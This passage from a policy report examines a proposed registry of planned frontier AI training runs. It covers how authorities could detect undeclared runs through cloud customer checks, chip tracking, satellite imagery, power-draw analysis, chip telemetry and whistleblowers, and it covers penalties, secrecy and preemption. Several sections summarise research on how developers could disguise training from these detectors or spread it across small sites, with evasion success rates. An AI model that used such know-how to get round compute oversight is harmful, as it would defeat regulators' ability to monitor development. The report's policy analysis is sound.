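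| Mergers | High: two parties, many advisers and a new owner | Officials screen each filing within a deadline | Usually a few million dollars; $250 million in one case |
| Nuclear plants | Medium: satellites can see construction, but not always its purpose | Inspectors use them to check the plant and plan monitoring | No fines; a rebuke from the board and UN sanctions |

The size of the possible fine explains little of the difference. Under the American trials law, sponsors faced fines of more than $10,000 a day, yet most reported results late or not at all, while journals got thousands of trials registered without being able to fine anyone. Compliance seems to depend more on whether people need something they can get only by filing. Companies must notify the authorities before they can legally complete a large merger, and researchers must register a trial if they want a leading journal to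 publish it. By the time trial results are due, the sponsor may already have everything it wanted from the trial, and filing is just extra work.

A registry of intent that requires only notice would have the same weakness, because a developer could train its model just as well without filing. Reserving advanced chips for companies that file, as Belfield suggests, would help. Without some such restriction, the registry would depend on the authority's ability to find undeclared training runs and its willingness to punish the companies behind them.

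A training run is easier for outsiders to detect than ordinary data processing but harder to detect than a nuclear plant, because they may notice a large data centre without knowing what its owner is using it for. There would be far fewer filings than in Europe's data registers, and probably fewer than there are mergers. An AI authority would therefore have time to read them, but would find it harder to learn what developers had left out.

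## Could a regulator find a training run that was not declared?

An undeclared run is easier to notice if it lasts a long time or occupies many chips, but a developer with more chips needs less time. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 30,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of it:

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

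On 200,000 newer chips that are two and a half times as fast, the same job takes about six days.

| Cluster, running at 40% of top speed | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 chips at 10^15 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 30,000 chips at 10^15 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 200,000 chips at 2.5 × 10^15 | 14 hours | 6 days |

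Belfield assumed in 2024 that the most capable systems would take months to train and use a large share of a company's computing power. Inspectors who visited a data centre every 90 days would always find a 96-day run in progress, but would have only about a 6% chance of arriving during a six-day run.

The faster cluster is much harder to hide, though. An authority would almost certainly know that a site with 200,000 chips existed, but would need to find out what the chips were doing in a particular week. With 1,000 chips, a run that passes the European threshold would last most of a year, but the authority would first have to find the building.

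### Cloud providers and customer checks

A company that rents out chips knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Belfield would require American companies to report their large data centres and any large computing jobs they run for foreign customers. An official could compare these reports with the registry and write to any customer that had rented 30,000 chips for three months without filing a declaration. The 2024 federal draft would have made companies report very large clusters, but it never took effect.

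Provider reports help only if the provider knows who its customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, based on a copy of the document from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Officials have since imposed similar checks in individual deals over chips for foreign data centres, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

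Microsoft, which would have to do much of the checking, now supports the idea. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, December 2026) asks governments to expand KYC rules so that providers identify who is obtaining enough computing power to train a frontier model and who ultimately controls it. Providers would also watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. Microsoft wants countries to agree on a common minimum, because otherwise a customer could go wherever the checks were weakest.

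A provider can confirm a customer's identity and still be wrong about what the customer is doing. It can learn more from technical records it already keeps, such as power consumption and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results came from customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a customer divides a job between providers. An authority that received reports from all providers could add the parts together if each report gave the same customer name or ultimate owner.

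These checks are least useful where a developer owns its data centre, because no outside landlord can report the developer. Officials then need evidence from other sources.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Training a large model requires chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A government that could see these companies' sales records would know where most new chips went first.

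Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has linked 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 30 clusters of 30,000 chips, although the owners of most of these chips probably use them for ordinary work and never announced buying them.

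Sales records also go out of date when owners resell or move chips. Belfield proposes a register with a unique number for each advanced chip, backed by random audits. Other researchers have proposed that chips answer timed signals from servers at known locations. Because a signal can't travel faster than light, a quick answer would prove that the chip was near the server. Either measure would help an authority find a cluster, but neither would reveal what the cluster was computing.

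Satellite images can reveal large clusters whose chips nobody has tracked, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. About 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which can each perform up to roughly 10^15 operations per second, draw around 10 megawatts. They could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but would need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machines that few buildings of that size have. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

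A satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

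Electricity records can help a regulator find sites about the size of the 30,000-chip cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so that cluster would need roughly 40 MW. A data centre's demand also stays high through the night, when most offices use much less. However, cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the US government has identified 137 of them. A small cluster drawing 0.1 MW would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

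Researchers already use satellite images and building permits to map large data centres, and a regulator could do the same now. It would need power companies to cooperate to get electricity records, and those might not include a site that generated its own power.

### Is the cluster training a model or serving users?

A cluster that draws 40 MW day and night could be training a model or running a finished one for millions of users. The two look identical from a satellite, but three studies from 2026 suggest that detailed measurements of power use could distinguish them.

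During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again, typically about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Chips that serve users usually have no such rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the rhythm with a meter on a data centre's main supply. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, but it could stay outside the owner's control and would reveal nothing about the model.

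In simulations, the method recognised at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training when the owner did not try to hide it. It also raised a false alarm in 1% of recordings without a large training run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre with no such run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined a whole day's recordings and got false alarms at about 0.1% of these sites.

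They then simulated owners who tried to conceal their training. The most successful method still went undetected after a day in 13% of runs, and watching for longer would still have missed many of those. In a small experiment, however, a developer using this method needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If that held for large models, the 96-day run would take about 186 days, giving inspectors and whistleblowers about twice as long to discover it. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute a frontier developer would need could be very different.

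Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on the power supply of a single chip to distinguish training from serving users and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But they took ten million readings a second, and a regulator would need access to individual chips to do the same.

A simpler source is the information that chips already record about themselves, such as their temperature, memory use and power draw. Training is difficult to disguise completely because it takes about three times as much calculation per token as running the model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy in about 1,400 test jobs. When they posed as an evader who had studied their detection software, its accuracy against unfamiliar disguises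 fell to between 43% and 87%.

The readings are useful only if the owner can't falsify them, which would take tamper-resistant hardware that governments do not yet require. False positives also matter. Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips that only served users would have around 300 chips flagged at any moment.

These results are encouraging. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that nobody had systematically tested deliberate evasion. But the most realistic of the three methods for a regulator, the meter on the main supply, has so far been shown to work only on simulated power data, because measurements of whole data centres are commercial secrets. Work other than training can also have a regular rhythm, for example when a company runs a model on a large batch of documents overnight.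 Reinforcement learning is even harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for users.

All three methods have a more basic limitation for a registry. A leading developer's data centre may be running a declared project, dozens of small experiments and some fine-tuning at the same time, so detecting training there would not show that a run was undeclared. The authority needs to know whether any of those jobs is large enough to require declaration and is missing from the registry, but Kimpson and colleagues say their method cannot measure a run's size. Their method would be most useful at a site whose owner says it only serves users.

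### Auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

If a data centre runs many legitimate training jobs, an auditor could compare its total computing with the amount used by jobs the company can explain. Belfield suggests that auditors receive ongoing, anonymised reports on how busy the largest data centres are. They could check these reports by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be working on something else. The test would not show what that work was, so the company would still have to account for it.

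The accounts would have to be precise. In 90 days, the cluster of 200,000 fast chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would be 6% of that, and an auditor who accepted 10% of the total as "miscellaneous research" could miss it. The same run would use all the capacity of the 30,000-chip cluster for a quarter. Auditors could also repeat small parts of a declared job to check that it produced the reported results, which would make it harder for a company to misreport one project as another.

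Usage audits of this kind are only proposals, and so are resident AI inspectors, although AB 1 would place evaluators inside large developers in California. Scher cites the precedent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. A resident inspector could ask engineers why a block of chips had been busy all week and read the plans for the next model, which would give context that meters can't provide. But the inspector would know mainly about their assigned site and company, and might hear nothing about computers rented elsewhere.

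Scher also suggests that companies regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, confirming that no forbidden research is under way. A registry could ask for similar statements confirming that the company has declared every large run. To hide a run, a manager would then have to keep it from the signatories or persuade them to lie.

Officials who suspect a company of an undeclared training run can use search warrants, which most countries have for ordinary crimes. A search could turn up evidence because researchers write down their ideas and results. But officials first need a reason to suspect the company, and a tip from an employee is one of the likeliest.

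Scher's list of ways to find secret AI projects, ordered roughly by priority, starts with whistleblowers. An employee can tell the authority what a cluster is for, who approved the work and whether managers decided not to file a declaration. The European AI Office already has a secure channel for such reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10 and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

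A percentage reward might be less tempting under a registry. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so a similar scheme would pay at most $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who expects to lose a very well-paid job. Employees also have to know that their employer should have filed a declaration. An engineer training a model may reasonably assume that the legal department has filed it. The authority could help by letting staff at each company check whether their project is in the registry.

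### Training spread over several sites

Developers can train one model in several places at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers at different sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people or groups contribute computers without a central coordinator. INTELLECT-1, for example, had contributors in many locations.

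A large company that connects several big data centres isn't much harder to find, because each site is visible by itself. It is harder to find a developer that uses many sites too small to attract attention. The chips in a training run normally exchange data over extremely fast connections, which is why companies put them in the same building. New methods need far less communication, so ordinary internet connections may be enough to link the sites.

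Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated the cost of spreading a training run across sites that are each smaller than any proposed reporting limit for computing clusters. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times as much as in a single data centre. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need $3.8 billion of hardware and more than 4,700 sites.

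The larger run would also be a poor use of money. Small sites limit the size of the model, and Rahman estimates that a well-designed conventional run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would produce an equally good one. A developer would need about 75,000 advanced chips and people to maintain thousands of sites, any of whom could reveal the project. A company seems very unlikely to do this to avoid declaring a run, though a secret project to evade a ban might.

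The $31 million figure is more worrying, since many companies and nearly every government could afford it. But it comes from a simulation, and the largest published run of the kind Rahman used to calibrate that simulation took only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman is confident that developers could pass the threshold this way but much less confident about the exact costs, particularly for the biggest runs.

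Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help, according to Rahman, because the amounts of data are small and almost all traffic is encrypted. Limits on internet speed would be impractical. Keeping track of chips works better, partly because a developer using scattered sites needs more chips. Rahman also recommends rewarding whistleblowers and basing registration limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed, since small sites need a lot of memory to train a large model.

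Officials can also write the law to count connected sites together, as the US government did in a November 2026 rule on foreign access to American chips.

### Runs abroad

A national registry can require companies based in the country to declare their training runs, even when the computers are abroad. Checking for runs abroad is harder, because the authority can't send inspectors into another country or demand its electricity records without that country's consent. It can buy satellite images of a foreign data centre, but these would show the building without identifying the customers.

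Until recently, American officials had little control over who used American chips abroad. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country. The bureau issued a new rule to prevent existing restrictions from being "circumvented through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

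The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to firms based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This includes firms whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so the data centre has to find out who owns its customers. A data centre that already serves such firms has 90 days to get a licence.

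The official limit for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 750 chips as fast as an H100 would reach that limit. Running at 40% of top speed, they would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26, so the rule applies to customers much smaller than most registries of intent would cover. It also adds together the chips at data centres that work as a single system.

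However, the licence requirement applies whatever the computing power is for, even if a Chinese company needs it to run a shopping website's chatbot rather than to train a model. The rule doesn't cover a British-owned company that trains a frontier model in Britain, or anyone who uses only Chinese chips. An American registry could learn from licence applications which foreign data centres have large Chinese customers, but it would learn very little about what those customers are building.

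Fuller checks would need an agreement between governments. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify national systems, with advanced chips going only to countries that passed. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested such an inspection. A government that suspected another country of running a secret AI project would also take a diplomatic risk by accusing it, and might rely on its own intelligence services instead, as governments did with Iran's nuclear plant at Fordow.

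### Which undeclared runs would come to light?

A regulator would probably discover an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP or more by a well-known company in its own country. The company's data centres are too big to hide, hundreds of employees may know about the project, and any cloud provider involved would have records of it. If the company released the model, outsiders would estimate its training compute and ask why the company had not declared the run. But the regulator might find out only after training had finished, particularly for a six-day run, and so could lose the early warning that the registry exists to provide.

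Large companies are more likely to leave out a project by describing it as something else. A company might classify a large reinforcement learning run as an update to an old model, or as a collection of separate experiments. Satellite images and power readings could not settle whether that classification was right, so the authority would need the company's job records and access to its engineers. Legislators who want these runs declared should therefore prioritize audits and whistleblower protection.

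An authority is much less likely to find an unknown developer with a few thousand chips, a run spread over many small sites, or a project that a foreign government is protecting. Detection also depends heavily on the threshold. With 10,000 chips, about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably reveal, a developer needs more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25. A developer with a tenth as many chips could reach the European threshold within a year in an ordinary-looking building. Officials could therefore enforce the American threshold reasonably well with evidence from outside, but would have to rely much more on chip records and informants to enforce the European one.

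## What legal powers, penalties and secrecy rules would a registry need?

A registry law needs different rules for a missing declaration, a false declaration and an honest plan that later changed. When an authority discovers an undeclared training run, the company may have hidden it, or may have planned a smaller run that grew.

Under the registration clause of New York's RAISE Act, a large developer owes $1,000 a day whether it files no disclosure statement or files false information, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A company with something to hide therefore risks no larger penalty under that clause by lying than by not filing, and a false statement is harder to notice than a missing one.

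### Missing, false and outdated declarations

A missing declaration is the easiest failure to prove, because the authority has to show only that the training run was large enough to require one and that nobody filed. The law could impose a modest daily fine until the company files, whatever its excuse, and reserve heavier penalties for companies that knew they should have filed. American law on foreign agents already singles out deliberate offenders. As *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes, people who agree to act for a foreign government or other foreign principal must register within ten days, and those who wilfully fail to do so face up to five years in prison.

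To penalise a false declaration, the authority also has to show what the company knew. Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime in the United States, so a federal registry would not need a new offence for the worst cases. California's SB 53 prohibits certain false or misleading statements, but legislators narrowed the ban to exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. That exemption is sensible for forecasts but too generous for facts a company can look up, such as how many chips it has rented. The EU is stricter about facts, because the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

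A company that declares its plan honestly and later changes it has done nothing wrong, so the law should punish it only if it fails to update its declaration. ARI's proposed protection for good-faith corrections would suit such cases.

### Which changes are material?

New York requires a large developer to file again after any material change to its disclosure statement, and every two years even if nothing has changed. California and New York both let each large developer write its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If a registry did the same, the companies that most wanted to avoid filing updates would file few of them.

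No law yet contains a test for material changes to a training plan, but legislators could start with these:

| Part of the plan | Update needed | No update needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The expected total rises more than 30% above the declared figure, or crosses a legal threshold | The run uses 20% more than planned and crosses no threshold |
| Data category | The developer adds data that affects a new group of people or creates a new kind of risk | The developer changes the mix of sources it has already declared |
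| Purpose | A model planned for customer service will now help design other AI models | The company adds a second customer-service product |
| Location | Training moves to another country, another owner's chips or a less secure site | Training moves between two declared sites |

The 30% figure matches the error the European Commission accepts in compute estimates. The authority should measure every increase from the original declaration. Otherwise a developer could raise its total by 25% three times, almost doubling it, without filing an update.

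The deadline for reporting a change should depend on whether anyone can undo it. A developer should report new data or a new site before using it, because officials can't easily remove data from a trained model or recover stolen weights. It could report extra compute within four business days of deciding to use it, the period in ARI's reporting proposal.

Purpose is the weakest of the four tests because a general-purpose model has many uses. It might be better to ask who will use the model first, and for what.

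### Why intent is hard to disprove

Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 30,000 chips, each running at 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations per second. The run should take 87 days. On day 87 the company files an update to say that it will continue with reinforcement learning because the results are so good. It trains for another 113 days and ends with about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the declared figure.

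An official suspects that the company always planned the larger run and declared the smaller one to avoid questions. The official then discovers that the company had leased the chips for 200 days from the start. The lease is consistent with that suspicion, but also with the company's explanation that long leases are cheaper and that it had meant to use the chips to serve customers after day 87.

Emails might not settle the matter either. If an executive wrote "if this works, we keep going", the company had a conditional plan and declared the part it was sure about. Its managers may also have disagreed about how likely the extension was. To prove a lie, the authority would have to show what the company as a whole expected on the day it filed.

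The form could avoid this problem by asking less about intentions and more about commitments, such as how many chips the company has reserved and until when, how much money its leaders have approved, and the most compute it would use if training went well. In the example, the official would have seen the 200-day lease on the first day and asked about it then. If the company later exceeded its declared maximum without filing an update, the authority could prove the violation from the compute records alone.

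### Fines and the cost of a run

A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same 30,000 chips would take 96 days and, at $2 an hour per chip, cost about $138 million, which is far more than the state fines.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a $138 million run |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on turnover; can exceed the whole cost |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.7% |
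| New York RAISE Act, general penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.7%, then 2.2% |
| New York RAISE Act, registration clause | $1,000 a day | 0.07% if the failure lasts 96 days |

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the EU's maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several times the cost of the training run. The €15 million maximum applies to a newcomer that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing.

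The American figures were once higher. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. CCIA, a technology trade group, compared an earlier version of New York's bill unfavourably with California's, pointing out that New York's had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Even $30 million would have been about a fifth of the cost of the training run.

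To deter a company, a fine must exceed what the company gains by not filing, divided by the chance of getting caught. That amount can be less than the cost of the training run. If a company thinks avoiding an official's questions is worth $5 million and the authority has a one in four chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $20 million. The California fine would deter that company only if it covered many separate violations, or if the company worried more about its reputation.

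SB 53's penalty clause also covers less than a registry would need. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), it applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Legislators could use the existing clause by adding a declaration to the list of required documents, but its $1 million limit would then apply.

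### Orders to stop training

The 30,000 chips in the example cost $1.44 million a day. Unless the developer found other work for them, an order that left them idle for one day would cost it more than California's maximum fine for a violation. The developer would also lose time to its competitors, which may matter more.

ARI would let senior federal officials halt dangerous development immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. Three days of idle chips would cost the developer in the example $4.3 million.

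A missing form isn't evidence of severe harm, so a registry would need the milder power to order a pause in an undeclared run until the company files. A company that had forgotten could file the same afternoon and resume from its last checkpoint, having lost a few hours, but one with something to hide would have to disclose the run, lie about it or leave the chips idle.

New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine, according to Gluck. An injunction could be a way to get such an order. The EU's powers apply mainly to models on the market. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses, but these measures would not stop a company from training a model it had not yet released.

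Losing access to chips would be harsher than any of these penalties. It would affect every project at the company, including declared ones, and perhaps customers who depend on its products. American export law already lets officials withhold chips from many foreign buyers, but Congress would probably have to create a similar power over American companies. Regulators could reasonably reserve that penalty for developers that repeatedly and deliberately hide large runs.

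### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government direct industry towards defence needs. Section 705 of the Act lets officials demand information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

Supporters of applying the Act to AI point out that the Commerce Department has long used it to survey industries that matter to defence. In its 2024 draft rule, which Belfield quotes, the department argued that the government needed to know how companies protect their models, because it could not easily rely on a model without knowing whether the model could withstand an attack.

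Opponents replied that a survey describes an industry at one moment, whereas the draft would have permanently required companies to report every quarter, even those that sell nothing to the armed forces. Their position grew stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

No court decided the question for AI, because President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final. The defence argument is persuasive for some parts of a declaration, such as security and hacking ability, but weak for others, such as which novels a model will be trained on. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically, so a registry meant to last would be safer with its own law.

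### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The ruling in xAI's case against California's data law suggests that courts would more readily uphold a requirement to report confidentially than one to report publicly.

A 2024 decision makes that less certain. California had required online services to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material, and to give the state these assessments on request. Although the assessments were confidential, the federal appeals court for the western states found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech and act on them. Weeks later, the same court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

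Supporters of a registry can answer that companies have filed tax returns, accounts and merger notices for decades without winning such cases. The number of chips in a data centre is a fact, and reporting it doesn't commit a company to any view. A forecast that a model will be dangerous is closer to an opinion, so the duty to declare one is the most likely to fail in court. The state could reasonably reply that it is asking what a product can do, not which ideas people should see. The appeal in xAI's case may clarify some of this, but it concerns public disclosure about data, so it's unlikely to settle the law for confidential training plans.

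### Federal override of state law

A state registry also faces federal opposition. KPMG warns that the state AI laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directs the Justice Department to contest such laws in court. However, overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision, and a president cannot do it by order alone.

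US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such an act, the Great American AI Act, in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would override state laws for three years and, in exchange, require an independent third party to assess developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

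In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, let companies challenge the decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. In September the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes the bill as the most likely route to action in 2026, but reports that negotiators disagreed about how far it should go. Neither proposal had become law by early December, so the state laws still stood.

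The case for a federal override is that one company's training run can involve offices, chips and customers in several states, and that protecting models from foreign spies is a national job. Fifty registries with different forms would also be a nuisance. So far, though, the states have largely copied each other. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the Illinois law as based on those of New York and California, with compulsory third-party audits added. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give the country something like a single rule without action by Congress.

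The stronger objection to an override is that it could remove state duties without replacing them. ARI proposes a compromise in which obeying a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. A state registry of intent would then survive until Congress created a federal equivalent, though it probably would not survive under the House draft.

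### Public and confidential filings

A thief who gained access to a complete registry would learn when each company's next model will exist, where its weights will be stored and how well the company guards them. It would be foolish to keep all of that in one database that every official could open.

The public could see which companies have filed, when they filed, the broad kinds of data they will use and whether they consider their security adequate. The authority would also hold the expected dates, the compute, the forecasts and the testing plans. It could keep the exact location of the chips and how they are protected in a separate system that only a few people could open. For the most sensitive details, such as known weaknesses in a company's defences, inspectors could read the documents at the company without taking copies.

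Existing laws contain some secrecy rules that a registry could use. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without the names of their contacts. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed, as far as secrecy and security allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can therefore check later whether a company removed a trade secret or merely something embarrassing. ARI would exempt confidential filings from freedom of information requests and have the government publish a combined report each year.

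Before anyone files, the law should specify what officials will publish. In a 1984 case about pesticide registration, the Supreme Court held that if the government promises to keep a company's data secret and then discloses it, it may owe the company compensation. A company that files knowing the data will become public has a much weaker claim.

Competition law is another reason to be careful about who sees developers' plans. Developers that exchanged training dates and computing plans directly could use the information to agree on when to release models or what to charge. Belfield argues that giving the information to the public or the government shouldn't raise this problem, and that companies could share sensitive security practices through a third party or a government process. He is probably right about the government. A public registry of future plans is riskier. In an industry with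 few leading companies, each could see when no rival was about to release a better model, and keep its prices high without any agreement. The authority could avoid most of that risk by publishing only industry totals until each model's release.

### The unpublished White House framework

Secrecy can also protect the largest companies from competition. The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by 1 August 2026, as a presidential order in June had required, but showed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

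A company that has read the rules can run the right tests early and plan its release around the review, while others may spend months preparing the wrong evidence. Investors may also hesitate to back a model that the government could hold up for unknown reasons. The framework is officially voluntary, but ARI says the administration is regularly preventing releases under criteria it has not specified. The informed companies' advantage may have been smaller than the coalition feared, since even those at the briefings were still unsure afterwards how the review would work.

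The government has a fair reason to keep its exact test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn what officials were worried about. But that doesn't justify hiding who has to submit a model, what they must provide, how long officials may take or how to appeal. A registry should likewise keep companies' plans confidential but publish its own form, thresholds, deadlines and definition of a material change. It could also publish anonymized examples of past decisions, so that a small developer without a Washington office could learn how officials apply the rules.

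### Who would read the filings?

Guha and colleagues warn that registration is harder than it looks. Officials must check that the filings are accurate, which can require a detailed audit, and they may lack both the staff and the legal power to carry one out. Guha and colleagues also worry that if even a small share of models had to register, officials could miss the few that mattered. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023.

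A high threshold for registration would keep the number of filings manageable. Suppose an authority receives 30 declarations a year and four updates to each, or 150 documents. If an official spends two working days on each document, reading them all takes 300 days, which is less than two full-time jobs. If the authority also audits ten projects a year, with a team of four spending 30 working days on each, the audits take another 1,200 days. The office would then need about seven people, most of them auditors. These workloads are invented, but they suggest that acting on the filings would take much more staff time than reading them.

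Auditors would also be hard to find. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on how to carry out SB 53, argues that California needs to get better at evaluating models and decide how to sort incident reports by urgency. Its contributors' later jobs illustrate the competition for such people. One of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, has gone to Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball has gone to OpenAI. An authority would need to pay well and to limit how soon departing staff could join a developer whose rivals' secrets they know.

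At present California mostly has to trust what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Compulsory audits will give Illinois some help in checking compliance. New York makes large developers share the cost of running its disclosure programme, so the office doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for funds. A registry could be funded the same way, with the legislature fixing the total so that companies couldn't shrink the office's budget by lobbying against its fee.

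Guha and colleagues conclude that registration is most clearly worthwhile when it informs a government decision. A registry of intent could help officials decide which models to test, which sites to inspect or whom to warn after an incident. Guha and colleagues also consider registration useful as an index. If three companies report failures in tools built on one model, officials need a consistent name or number for that model to connect the reports.

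### Does registration lead to licensing?

Opponents fear that once the government has a list of planned training runs, it will soon want to approve them. Existing law gives this fear some support. Guha and colleagues note that regulators often blur registration and approval. American pesticide makers must "register" a product, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency first weighs its costs and benefits and can refuse. New York already bars large developers from developing a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the costs. The state doesn't judge developers' plans, but legislators could add that step with a short amendment.

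California's recent history is the best evidence for the fear. SB 53, a transparency law, passed in September 2025. Fifteen months later, legislators introduced SB 27, which would limit research compute and let the government change the limits over time. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier. He also mentions SB 11, another new bill, which would impose an outright moratorium.

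Refusing a registry of intent looks like a poor defence against licensing. California moved from requiring transparency to proposing limits without one. Its legislators changed their minds because of the incidents of 2026 and the speed of AI progress, and probably would have done so whatever forms companies had been filing. The federal government went further with even less preparation. It began holding up releases without any register of planned training runs, and senators are discussing a formal power to block releases. Officials may also be more inclined to stop a project they know little about.

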